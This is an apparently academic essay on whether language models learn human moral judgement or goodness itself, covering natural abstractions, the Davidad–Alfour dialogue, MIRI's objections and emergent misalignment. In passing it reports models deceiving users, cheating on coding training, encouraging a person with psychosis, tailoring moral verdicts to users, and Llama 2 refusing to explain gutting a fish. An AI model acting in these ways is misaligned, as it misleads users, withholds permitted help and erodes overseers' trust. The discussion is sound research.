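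Bender and Koller's claim is testable only where it predicts that a model will fail at something, and those predictions have done badly. The rest of the claim depends on their definition of meaning as a link to communicative intent, and test scores cannot show that a definition is wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs, so test scores cannot refute their view either, even if a model always gave excellent moral advice. Evidence about a model's inner workings could bear on whether it has intentions, but only if philosophers first agreed on what an intention in a neural network would look like.

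Experiments can answer part of the question raised by Moral Twin Earth. Researchers can test whether a model's use of "unjust" changes in response to new facts and arguments, as Sayre-McCord's account requires, but not whether there is a moral kind for the word to refer to.

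## The view that models have learned what people count as good

According to the human-judgement hypothesis, a model has learned what people count as good, which is more than learning phrases but less than knowing what is really good. The main argument for it concerns which ways of storing judgements of good and bad make text easiest to predict.

### The argument from prediction

People judge many kinds of conduct by the same recurring considerations, such as whether someone got hurt, whether the harm was deliberate and whether the victim had agreed to it. Suppose there are twenty of these, each either present or absent in a given case. They can combine in 2²⁰ ways, which is more than a million. A model that stored a separate verdict for each combination would need that many entries and would have no basis for judging a combination it hadn't seen. A model that had learned how much each consideration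 counts would need only twenty numbers, plus some more for the ways they interact, since consent makes a punch acceptable in a boxing ring but does little to excuse a bribe. The second model would need less storage and would predict unfamiliar cases better, so training should favour it.

A concept of approval also helps a model predict text that contains no explicit verdict. In a novel that never calls a man cruel, his neighbours might still stop greeting him after he drowns some kittens. A buyer who describes a leaking kettle will probably ask for a refund. Knowing how people judge things helps with these predictions, whether or not those judgements are correct.

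The argument works only if the cases are too varied, and the model too small, for memorising to be enough. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns and so can be predicted only if memorised. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of a model's adjustable numbers). Models trained on real text memorised particular passages until they ran out of room, then began to replace these with general patterns. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. If the same figure holds at that size, the model can store 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of its training text.

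A model with spare capacity can memorise its training text. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a model with 1,930 parameters recalled only 8.2% of a list of facts about capital cities, while one with 6,220 parameters recalled them all. A large model cannot store the whole web, but it can easily store proverbs, commandments and the standard philosophical dilemmas. Good answers about those are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a concept, and the argument from prediction is stronger for cases with new details.

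Even when a model has to generalise, it may not learn a concept of approval. Words for injury and deceit go with condemnation so often that a model could get most of the improvement in prediction by responding to those words. The rest might be too small or too hard for training to find. A model could also learn unrelated rules for violence, table manners and film reviews. The argument gives a reason to expect a concept of what people count as good, but researchers still have to check whether models have it.

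### Morality "in concept"

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, reach a similar conclusion from a theory of meaning. On their theory, a concept consists of its connections to everything it signifies and everything that signifies it. Fairness, for example, is connected to impartiality, norms of behaviour and the link between effort and reward. A child learns the concept by absorbing these connections from other people, and passes on a slightly altered version whenever she complains that something is unfair. They hold that values exist only as products of this shared history. A model trained on a society's text absorbs the connections too, so a base model has already grasped morality "in concept" if the text represents the society faithfully.

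Pock and colleagues argue that communication favours what people have in common over any one person's experience, and that text is a good record of what they share. A body, they argue, would tie a model to one point of view. Bender and Koller hold nearly the opposite view, that a learner needs something outside text. Pock and colleagues' argument is more plausible for fairness, which people have developed largely by talking about it, than for the pain that makes cruelty matter.

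Pock and colleagues conclude that when developers train a base model on human ratings, they remove most of the moral systems it had already learned and leave their own. The polling experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues supports only part of this conclusion, because post-training narrowed the models' answers but mostly left their knowledge of disagreement intact.

The theory also makes it difficult to say when a model has made a mistake. Pock and colleagues imagine a model whose outputs treat helping a friend spread fake news as acceptable, and suggest that this might reveal a moral outlook that exists in society. It could also be a bad prediction, and only evidence from outside the model, such as a survey, could show which it is. They accept that models can fail to reflect their data, and that the data leave out a great deal, especially from cultures that pass on their traditions orally.

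### The dispute over GPT-4

Before language models worked well, many people who worried about advanced AI expected that someone would have to write down what humans want and would get it wrong. Nate Soares warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the program might match its designers' intentions poorly. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of such machines. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a story about a man who asks a genie to get his mother, who is trapped in a building, further from its centre. The genie could do this by throwing her out.

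After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, people found that it usually did what they meant. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore think alignment easier than they had. Barnett distinguishes three achievements: an AI that understands human values, though it might lie about them or stay silent; a function that outputs, on request, how good or bad an outcome is by human standards; and an AI that cares about bringing about good outcomes. He accepts that MIRI always expected advanced AIs to understand human values, but says that its researchers expected the other two to be difficult. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes, but argues that it comes close to providing the function, because anyone can ask it about an outcome and get an answer about as good as an average person's.

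Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never thought, at any point since 1996, that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would approve of. He said the hard part was getting it to prefer those things, and that the genie story was about this problem. In his view, because human wishes are complicated, more has to be put into the machine's preferences, so more can go wrong.

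Another commenter summarised Barnett as claiming that a very short program could now point to human values by calling GPT and asking it what's good. A critic answered that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up, and nobody thinks that solves anything. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and would know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system making it.

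A further comment in the thread explains that a full description of human values may be very long, but a system that already has a detailed model of the world may need only a little more information to identify them. If that model contains a million concepts, picking out one of them takes only about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. However, "what the raters will mark as good" may take no more bits to pick out than "what people would approve of if they knew the facts", so a short description could pick out the wrong concept.

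The two sides disagreed about what MIRI had said in the past and about how reassuring the news should be, but they agreed that an AI can learn what people count as good. This agreement supports the middle view, since the claim was consistent with both sides' positions. However, Barnett's evidence came from GPT-4's answers after post-training, so it does not show how much of the knowledge GPT-4 had gained in pretraining, or whether the answers came from a general concept.

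### Concepts available before motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that knowing what is good and caring about it may be connected. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AIs will end up with strange, inhuman drives. They often compare training to natural selection, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but did not make them want as many descendants as possible. Carlsmith points out that natural selection could not have made humans care directly about genetic fitness, because for most of history no human had the concept. A language model, by contrast, needs to understand honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness very early. When later training rewards honest answers, the model already has a concept of honesty that its motives can form around.

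Carlsmith presents this as a reason to think human-like motives are more likely, but he says a model could know what honesty means without being motivated by it. He also thinks it plausible that current methods will produce motives that are alien in important ways. His argument requires only that a model has the concepts before post-training begins, not that they are natural abstractions, which any learner would arrive at.

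In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful. They imagine aliens who care about having the correct number of stones in their nests, and predict that some human reader will bring forty-one stones indoors to prove a point. Humans pick up concerns from all sorts of ideas they come across, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure, and that AIs probably won't share it. This is a fair objection to the idea that reading about kindness makes a system kind. It is weaker against Carlsmith, because developers not only expose models to the concept of honesty but also reward behaviour that fits it. It is still unclear whether the reward reinforces honesty or something close to it, such as seeming honest to a rater.

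### Whose judgement the model has learned

"What people count as good" is vague, because people disagree. For the deathbed lie in the earlier example, the model might have learned that 70% of writers condemn it, that the majority condemns it, or that this particular writer will. Pretraining favours the last of these. If s stands for a kind of writer, the model's best prediction is

P(wrong | text) = Σ P(s | text) × P(wrong | s, case)

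where the sum runs over all the kinds of writer. Suppose 60% of the text comes from strict writers, who condemn the lie nine times in ten, and 40% from lenient ones, who condemn it four times in ten. When nothing in the document reveals its author, the prediction is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. If the opening paragraph makes it 90% likely that the author is lenient, the prediction falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45.

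A well-trained base model predicts the average writer's judgement when it has no information about who is speaking. A developer who takes only the model's likeliest answer gets the majority's judgement. For most documents, the useful concept is "bad according to this person", which requires knowledge of both the case and the speaker. The middle view therefore requires a model to learn more than a single scale of approval, which would predict badly whenever writers apply different standards.

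Something similar happens in assistants, although they are supposed to be speaking for themselves. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by giving each model a conversation that implied one of twenty roles for the user, then asking how wrong various acts were. The ratings changed with the user's role, mostly for contestable acts governed by rules, and the direction of the change depended on how the user's profession related to the act. The twenty roles were not a representative sample, so the size of the effect could differ for other users. Yu and colleagues describe earlier work in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

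If a model rates an act differently for two users, it may be predicting what each of them thinks or would like to hear. This takes considerable knowledge of human judgement, but a model that does it may never make a judgement itself.

### Reporting a verdict and making one

An anthropologist can write that a village considers it wicked to whistle at night without thinking so herself. She expects the villagers to be angry with a boy who whistles, but she doesn't scold her own son for it. Similarly, a model that represents "people call this bad" should use that information to predict what those people will say and do. If the model also judges "this is bad", that judgement should affect what it recommends, praises or refuses to help with, even when the people described disagree.

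Models can represent what someone believes separately from what is true, at least for matters of fact. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes on the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, while it processed stories in which a character has a false belief. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the probes could separately identify the character's belief and the true state of affairs known to the reader. Later research found that the representation of the true state was fairly stable, but that the representation of the character's belief changed with irrelevant details of wording. If the same is true of evaluation, models may represent who disapproves less reliably than what happened.

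An experiment with film reviews comes closer to evaluation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, were testing a method that tries to find what a model knows without using any labelled examples. The method takes each review twice, once followed by the claim that it is positive (x⁺) and once by the claim that it is negative (x⁻), and trains a probe p on the activations to minimise

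[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when the probe gives one of the two claims a probability of 0. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the question can make both terms zero, although the hope had been that few things in a model's activations besides knowledge would do so. To show this in practice, they added a sentence to each review saying that a character called Alice thought it positive or negative, choosing her opinion at random. A probe can then make both terms zero by ignoring the review and giving a probability of 1 to the claim that matches Alice's opinion and 0 to the other.

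When they ran the method on Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, the probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. The model's activations still reflected both opinions, however. They fell into two main groups according to Alice's opinion, and each group divided again according to the reviewer's. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B, adding a step designed to remove distracting features like Alice's opinion before training the probe. On average, the probes then identified the review's sentiment more accurately.

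These results suggest that a researcher who finds a direction separating condemned acts from approved ones may have found a character's verdict and mistaken it for the model's. Even the "correct" answer in the film experiment was a person's opinion, since a positive review shows that the reviewer liked the film, not that the film was good. The experiment therefore distinguished Alice's judgement from the reviewer's, but did not distinguish either from any judgement by the model.

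Researchers could test whether a model does more than report people's judgements by writing stories in which the facts and the reported opinions vary independently. Villagers either force a stranger to work without pay or hire him on fair terms, and in each case they either approve of the arrangement or object to it. Researchers would look for one direction in the model's activations that tracks the villagers' approval and another that tracks how the stranger is treated, then alter each separately. If altering the first changes only the model's prediction of what the villagers will say, and altering the second changes the advice it gives a visitor who could help the stranger, the model is doing more than reporting the villagers' verdict.

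The advice might still follow what most English-language writers would say about forced labour. It could be a judgement even so, because people also learn their standards from others and then use them to decide what to do. The model would then be judging by human standards, as the middle view holds.

The distinction is harder to apply to a base model, which has no fixed role as a speaker. When it produces "this is bad", the judgement belongs to the writer implied by the preceding text, and a different opening would have implied a different writer. An assistant has a more stable character whose recommendations researchers can test, although its preferences may also change if a user asks it to play someone else.

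## The dispute over whether models have found goodness itself

A model that applies human standards will repeat any mistakes in them. Some researchers think the best recent models have gone further and learned what is actually good. Their case relies on the idea of a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is structured.

### Trees, temperature and natural abstraction

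An engineer can predict whether a sealed bottle of air will burst in the sun from the air's pressure, temperature and volume, without tracking any of the more than 10²² molecules in each litre. Collisions quickly scramble the molecules' positions, so those three numbers contain nearly everything about the gas now that helps predict its state later. Any learner with limited memory that has to predict gases therefore has good reason to form a concept like temperature.

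The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) that most of the high-level concepts people use are like this. If X is the full detail of some part of the world, a summary S(X) is natural when

P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | S(X))

for nearly any Y that is far away from X. Someone who knows the summary gains almost nothing by learning the rest.

Wentworth's usual example is a tree. The arrangement of cells in an oak's bark makes no detectable difference a hundred metres away, but knowing that the tree is an oak helps predict its acorns and what other oaks are like. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he points out that many neural networks trained only for prediction develop a simple internal signal for trees, sometimes a single neuron, despite differences in design and training data. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest could predict just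 as well without one. Wentworth's explanation is that real networks cannot store that much detail, so they keep the information that helps predict distant things.

One objection is that a concept may be natural only for learners with certain goals. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), Martín Soto suggests that pressure is useful to us because we care about large-scale patterns, and would be useless to someone who cared about the position of one particle. Wentworth replies that even someone trying to predict that particle's position from earlier data on the gas would find little of use beyond pressure, temperature and volume, unless the data came from very shortly before. If he is right, a learner's goals affect what it tries to predict much more than they affect which summary of the data helps.

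### Whether human values are natural in the same way

Human values look like a poor candidate for a natural concept, because evolution assembled them from whatever urges happened to help people reproduce, and an alien seems unlikely to arrive at the same collection. Wentworth answers that trees are biologically messy too, but "tree" is still a natural concept because it summarises what matters about them from a distance. He thinks "human" is natural in the same way, and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. In 2020 he gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple representation of human values.

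He was also unsure how the theory should treat properties, and values are properties of people rather than objects. He conceded that natural abstraction might be the wrong framework altogether, and that researchers might find the representation of values but fail to recognise it, because nobody knows what kind of thing values are.

Wentworth was much less hopeful that an AI would end up acting on human values. Ratings and other data about what people want are only a proxy for what they value. A model that already represents human values could use them to predict the ratings, but it could instead learn to model the raters, including their mistakes. The first outcome requires data good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how people produced the ratings, and Wentworth warned that no data might meet both conditions. He gave this outcome a 10–20% chance even if the model represented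 human values. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it does gives 7–14%, which fits his overall estimate of about 10%.

His estimates concern what humans value, which may differ from what is good. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth argues that people's values are what they yearn for when they imagine it, whereas "goodness", as people use the word, is whatever they tell one another to value. A gay man in a disapproving society may hear all his life that his attraction is bad without feeling it any less. Wentworth adds that nobody knows whether human values are "even A Thing at all". Commenters objected that he was describing desires rather than values, since someone can value helping a sick friend and still find the trip to the shops annoying. If Wentworth is right about how people use "good", a language model should learn that concept most easily of all, because people pass it on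 largely in words. The model would then have learned what a society says is good, including its errors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would share our concept of values. Commenting on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he says he wouldn't be surprised to find the concept of an electron inside an AI, because electrons are part of the environment. The concept "easy to understand" is different, because its boundary depends on people's own minds, and an AI for which nothing takes effort might have no equivalent. Yudkowsky calls human values "heavily reflective" in this sense. Another commenter replied that human behaviour also depends on human minds, so a system that predicts people well needs to represent those reflective concepts whether or not it shares them. The reply is persuasive for language models, whose training consists of predicting people. It supports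 the human-judgement hypothesis but gives no reason to think a model has found anything beyond human judgement.

### Davidad's thesis

David Dalrymple, who writes under the name Davidad, directs an AI safety research programme at ARIA, a British funding agency. He learned the phrase "natural abstraction" from Wentworth but uses it to make a bolder claim. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, he holds that somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, leading models came to grasp what it means to be good, "rather than merely mirroring human values". He calls this a phase transition, meaning that it happened abruptly.

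Davidad has changed his mind twice about whether a highly capable AI would also be moral. Until 2012 he expected any AI that surpassed humans at everything else to surpass them at morality too. AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol and the success of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, then persuaded him that a machine could become formidable at strategy without learning anything about right and wrong. He still thinks this is possible, but he now says that the most efficient way to acquire strategic ability has turned out to involve learning nearly all human concepts and "correcting" them, by which he means finding more coherent explanations.

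Suppose that in a model's training text, people condemn most lies but excuse surprise parties, and doctors of an earlier era think it kind to hide a fatal diagnosis. The model could store these as unrelated attitudes. It could also learn an explanation that fits both the condemned lies and the surprise parties, such as that a lie wrongs people when it takes away a decision they would have wanted to make. That explanation implies that the doctors were wrong.

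Pretraining doesn't obviously reward reaching that conclusion, because the model still has to predict what the doctors wrote. But a comment on Wentworth's 2024 essay suggests that it might, since predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem is easier for someone who knows the right answer. In the same way, a model might best predict people's muddled statements about their values by representing what they are trying to express and how they fall short. The analogy works only if people are aiming at the same thing, as students attempting the same problem are. Writers who disagree about cousin marriage may not be making errors about a single question.

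Davidad attributes much of models' grasp of goodness to later training. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), a second dialogue, he tells his interviewer, Vals, that pretraining on human literature already yields a "pretty good explanation" of being good. Developers then began using models to write and grade training data for later models, and he thinks this refines the explanation. He reports that Opus 4.5, which he says relied more on such AI feedback, came closer to goodness than OpenAI's o3, whose training relied more on human management and automatically checked answers. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that AI feedback has this effect. On his account, base models also have only a starting point, and most of the behaviour that impresses him comes from assistants.

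The weakest step in the argument is from coherence to truth. A model could also make the texts about lying coherent by concluding that doctors know best and that patients who resent being deceived are confused. Davidad expects learners who keep exploring to converge regardless of where they start. When Alfour objected that many great thinkers had explored all their lives without converging, Davidad agreed, but said he wasn't talking about the human scale.

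He does not claim that models reliably behave well. He agrees with Alfour that they often try to deceive their users, and says that they do not "robustly instantiate" the good. He argues that a calculus student who understands differentiation can still make mistakes in an exam, but that these mistakes follow a different pattern from those of a student who doesn't understand it, and practice corrects them faster. He blames the models' lapses partly on companies' hostile instructions, which are full of capitalised warnings about critical errors, and partly on training for coding tasks, which rewarded cheating. In the second dialogue, he distinguishes between learning a concept, acting on it by default, and acting on it under deliberate attack. He also describes current models more cautiously there, as "close enough to grokking Good", where "grokking" means coming to understand fully.

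These explanations lead to testable predictions, although they could also be used to protect the thesis from any evidence, by counting good behaviour as support and blaming bad behaviour on poor training. If hostile instructions cause a model to deceive people, it should deceive them less when researchers remove those instructions. If a model understands goodness the way the student understands calculus, correcting it on a few kinds of dishonesty should also improve its conduct on kinds the corrections didn't cover. But a model that had only learned what people count as honest could improve in the same way, so this result would not establish that the model had found goodness itself.

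### Evidence from long conversations

Davidad says that he regained confidence in a natural abstraction of good "as a result of talking to LLMs about it", and acknowledges that this should make some readers very suspicious. He thinks question-and-answer tests do not capture the concept at all, and that a misalignment score used by Anthropic tracks it unreliably. He thinks people with more than a thousand hours' experience of language models, himself included, can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. His method includes comparing how different versions of a model reply to the same conversation, or how one version replies under different instructions. He also points to falling misalignment scores and to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

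Alfour had expected long conversations to have this effect on him. He argues that people of any intelligence or temperament adapt to whatever they spend time with. They form associations and tastes, and begin to imagine how their companion would react to things. He also thinks the answers people draw from a model reflect their own psychology, and that people who can't get answers they understand stop using it. On this account, a person who believes in universal goodness may find a model articulate on the subject because he has spent months drawing such answers out of it.

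Alfour and Davidad continued the argument in replies to comments on the dialogue. Davidad advised users to insist on honesty and learn to notice increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour called this advice harmful, because someone who no longer notices deception may just have reached the limit of what they can detect. Davidad answered that he still encounters subtle deceptions every day, but believes he can perceive a more truth-seeking tendency beneath them. He also said he would have stayed away from language models if he had been protecting his own judgement, and that some people should remain uninfluenced by them.

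Even if the conversations did not impair Davidad's judgement, they would do little to show which hypothesis is right. A model that had learned very well what thoughtful people approve of would impress a thoughtful person just as much as one that had learned what is good. Agreement between models is also weak evidence, because the leading ones have all learned from large, overlapping collections of human writing. By contrast, the case for "tree" being a natural concept rests partly on different networks learning it from different data.

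Alfour would accept some impressions as evidence. He suggests putting models in many realistic moral situations and classifying how they act, or checking the assessments against those of moral experts or of a person both men consider exceptionally moral. These methods would make the claim depend less on one man's impressions, but they would still compare models with human judgement.

### Alfour's case, and where the two disagree

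Alfour, who has trained many language models, holds that no human or machine has discovered a natural abstraction of good. He thinks people reason tolerably about morality in situations close to ordinary experience, but that both their intuitions and their moral systems fail badly further from it. He trusts reasoning about situations that differ from the real world in one or two respects. When they differ in more, he says, conclusions mostly reflect which explanations a person happened to think of and how they weigh evidence.

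Alfour also argues that anyone who had found goodness should be able to answer practical questions, including those about abortion, embryo selection, better constitutions and what an all-powerful being should do. Davidad attempted some of these. He said that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks and extremely severe weight once the fetus could survive independently. Alfour replied that early abortion does carry moral weight for many people, and that babies can't survive without their parents either. On embryo selection, Davidad distinguished coercive programmes from voluntary ones, and those that shrink the gene pool from those that enlarge it. Alfour thought coercion mattered more, and that the second distinction depended almost entirely on how one chose to measure the gene pool. These exchanges don't show that the questions lack answers, but they give no sign that Davidad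 had access to answers others would recognise as correct.

Alfour thinks models do no better. When asked what the good policies are, he says, models give many contradictory answers that depend heavily on the prompt. He thinks a model can learn "our understanding of Good" more easily than good itself, which is close to the human-judgement hypothesis. Sensitivity to prompts is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a model that understood goodness perfectly could still play characters who don't. It counts against the thesis mainly when an irrelevant change to the prompt changes the answer and the prompt asks for no particular character.

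Alfour said that his conclusion depended on goodness not being a natural abstraction. To work out what one would expect to see if it were, the two compared morality with integration in calculus. Davidad said that an integral is a simple concept, even though computing one takes various seemingly unrelated tricks, and that aliens would have mostly the same tricks. Alfour replied that if morality were like this, we would have a standard definition of it and known solutions to whole classes of moral problems. Davidad offered the rule of law, rights to life and property, and animal welfare as partial solutions, and noted that mathematicians defined the integral many centuries after they could find the area of a circle. Alfour thought the rights had too many exceptions for anyone to claim to understand them.

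Davidad and Alfour also disagree about how to guard against errors in abstract reasoning. Davidad thinks an idea gains support when it coheres with many others. Alfour wants people to check each intermediate step against something observable, because rival explanations multiply faster than anyone can track. This difference explains much of the rest of their disagreement. If coherence is good evidence of truth, a model that makes human morality more coherent is probably improving it.

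A more practical dispute is about using models to treat mental health problems. Davidad predicts that within a few years people will widely recognise some models as safe and effective treatments. Alfour thinks that handing this treatment over to models because they score well on current measures would deprive people of evidence they need to work out what is good.

Davidad asked Alfour what evidence would change his mind, and Alfour described what he would count as moral progress. His examples included reliable solutions to coordination problems such as voting, knowledge of how to bring up children well, and widely accepted answers to disputes like euthanasia, as long as language models had not brought about that acceptance through mass delusion. Davidad predicts that confusion about the classic moral dilemmas will have largely dissolved by 2032. Alfour's condition makes this prediction hard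 to judge, because persuasive models could produce agreement whether or not they were right.

### A stand-in for goodness

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that something in a model separates good conduct from bad, but deny that it is goodness. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider a "goodness" direction in an AI's activations. They doubt that a superintelligence would bring about a good outcome by steering the world as far as it could along that direction, because many things correlate with goodness but sometimes diverge from it widely. The direction might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. As evidence that models make poor trade-offs, they cite Llama 2, which declined to explain how to gut a fish because it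 said this was unethical.

A stand-in for goodness can rank every familiar case correctly and still fail on others. Suppose x sentences of praise in a tutor's comments benefit a student by V(x) = x − x²/20. A little praise encourages the student, but too much crowds out criticism and eventually misleads. Tutors usually write zero to four sentences of praise. A learner that sees only those cases could fit the straight line P(x) = 0.1 + 0.8x, which stays within 0.1 of V in that range and ranks all five options correctly.

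| Sentences of praise | Real benefit, V | Stand-in score, P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 0 | 16.1 |
| 40 | −40 | 32.1 |

A system that uses P to choose among ordinary comments picks one with four sentences, which is the best of the usual options, but if it can write up to forty sentences, it picks forty, which does far more harm than saying nothing. Real ratings vary by much more than 0.1, so a learner would need a lot of ordinary data to notice that the true relationship curves. More powerful systems consider more extreme options, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares are not much reassured by good behaviour in today's models.

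The example assumes that the system maximises its score. Davidad rejects acting that way, and in his dialogue with Vals he says that maximising any single measure of the world is essentially "the root of all evil". He sees goodness as a way of taking in information and making decisions, so he could agree that steering hard along one direction would end badly. According to Davidad, Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to maximise anyway, because maximisers would outcompete the rest. Joe Carlsmith gives a different reply in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), arguing that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. In the example, P works well as a guide unless someone asks for forty sentences.

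Yudkowsky and Soares also repeat Yudkowsky's point from the dispute over GPT-4, that a system can understand what is good without being moved by it. This objection would stand even if the system's concept of good were flawless. They note that ChatGPT will say that nobody should egg on a person with psychosis, and then egg one on itself. Light training can make the same model profess virtue or vice, so they think the important question is what determines which character it plays. Davidad concedes part of this when he distinguishes learning a concept from acting on it. He hopes that further training will close the gap, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows how to grow an AI that robustly pursues one chosen concept.

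### Yudkowsky's reaction to emergent misalignment

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky, who is generally pessimistic about AI, as calling the first reports of emergent misalignment "possibly" the best AI news of the year so far. In that research, models trained further to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Yudkowsky inferred that the AI had a "central good-evil discriminator", so that training it to behave badly in one area made it behave badly in others. If good qualities are linked in this way, developers can influence an AI's hidden tendencies by training its visible behaviour. He thought this might let them push AI further, perhaps in biotechnology, before it turned on them.

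He did not think it changed the eventual outcome. He thought the tangle exists because language models are still poorly organised inside, like someone who has memorised a million routes through a town but has no map. A more capable system, in his view, would keep its knowledge of facts, its preferences and its knowledge of what people want to hear separate. He also saw a drawback, since an AI trained not to improve itself might one day do so anyway and then turn bad in general.

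One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes said that language models tend to make one "a monotheist moral realist", because good things cluster together and so do bad things, at least for now. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind already expected good behaviour to generalise, so he saw the experiment as bad news about how easily training can go wrong.

Mowshowitz's own explanation fits the human-judgement hypothesis better than the goodness hypothesis. He thinks the model learned to be "antinormative", doing whatever seems most obviously wrong. That behaviour depends on what people condemn, which he distinguishes from what is bad. For example, he says most people's moral intuition is that markets and profits are bad, but he thinks they are good. A single discriminator trained on people's verdicts would presumably make the same mistake. A distinction that applies across many subjects can therefore be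 evidence of a shared concept without being evidence that the concept is accurate.

### What realists and anti-realists have to say

Moral realists can take Davidad's thesis at face value, but they still have to explain how moral facts left traces in text that a model could learn from. This is easiest for realists who identify goodness with something observable, such as whether people flourish, because suffering and thriving affect what people write. Realists who think moral facts have no effects have to explain how training could be sensitive to them. They face the same question about human beings and could answer it for both by appealing to reason, but they would then need to argue that models reason about morality in the relevant way.

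Evolution makes the realist's task harder. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that some of our values are undermined by the way natural selection shaped them. For instance, if favouring relatives helped our ancestors to reproduce, people would probably think it right whether or not it was. A model that learned from their writing would inherit this belief, and making the belief coherent with other inherited ones might only entrench it. Dale and Saad argue that the problem arises on a wide range of views about the nature of morality, so giving up realism does not automatically avoid it.

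Davidad holds an unusual form of realism. He thinks of goodness as a policy that minds in different possible worlds would settle on without communicating, as they chose which other worlds to simulate. None of them could force the others to join, so the policy would have to benefit everyone, and it would also have to be easy to work out. He concludes that goodness is roughly a kind of flourishing that explores diverse possibilities and combines what they reveal, and he expects careful human reflection to reach the same conclusion. A commenter on the dialogue with Vals called the theory a "promissory note" and asked whether the largest coalition of such minds was well defined and whether its policy would be good for humans in the near term. Until those questions are answered, nobody can check a model's judgements against the theory.

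Vals also pointed out that people disagree about morality. Davidad accepted this as some evidence against moral truth, but replied that physicists disagree about how to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, and nobody concludes that there are no laws of physics. This comparison gives moral realism only limited support, because physicists largely agree on what observations would settle their dispute, if they could make them, while people have no comparable agreement about what would settle a dispute over abortion.

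Many anti-realists consider the thesis as Davidad states it false or confused, because they think there is nothing for models to find beyond what people value. Wentworth takes roughly this position in the comments on *Human Values ≠ Goodness*. He says that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own standards they should torture animals, and that people resist this conclusion mostly because they want their own values to be the universal good. On his view, a model could discover a great deal about what humans value, including things they don't know about themselves, but there would be no further moral fact to find. An anti-realist who thinks that moral language expresses attitudes can still call a model's judgement better than most people's, but she would be endorsing the judgement, not reporting that the model had detected a moral fact.

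Anti-realists can also accept that many learners would converge on a concept of good, because convergence does not give the concept authority. For example, every intelligent species might need a concept of revenge to predict its neighbours, but that would not make revenge right.

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Andrew Critch tries to take a position between the two camps. He builds on Thomas Schelling's work on coordination games, in which people who cannot communicate try to choose the same thing. Critch imagines a very diverse population of intelligent beings who try to give the same answer to a moral question, knowing only the question and the pressures that shape successful civilisations. An act has "Schelling goodness" if they would converge on calling it good. Anti-realists can treat this convergence as a fact about coordination, while realists can treat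 it as a clue to something deeper. The definition also makes it clearer what it would mean for models to have found more than human opinion. That claim is difficult to test, however, because humans and the models trained on their writing are a poor sample of all intelligent beings.

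## What agreement with human verdicts does and does not show

Most of the evidence about what models have learned comes from counting how often their verdicts on a set of cases agree with people's. Agreement is now high on many tests, but all three hypotheses can explain it.

### The ETHICS benchmark

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a test set of more than 130,000 items on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday moral intuitions. Crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of them. In one item about duty, someone asks, "Could you walk my dog now?" and the model has to say which replies are reasonable excuses. It is reasonable to reply that the dog had a walk half an hour ago, but not that the neighbours don't walk their dog.

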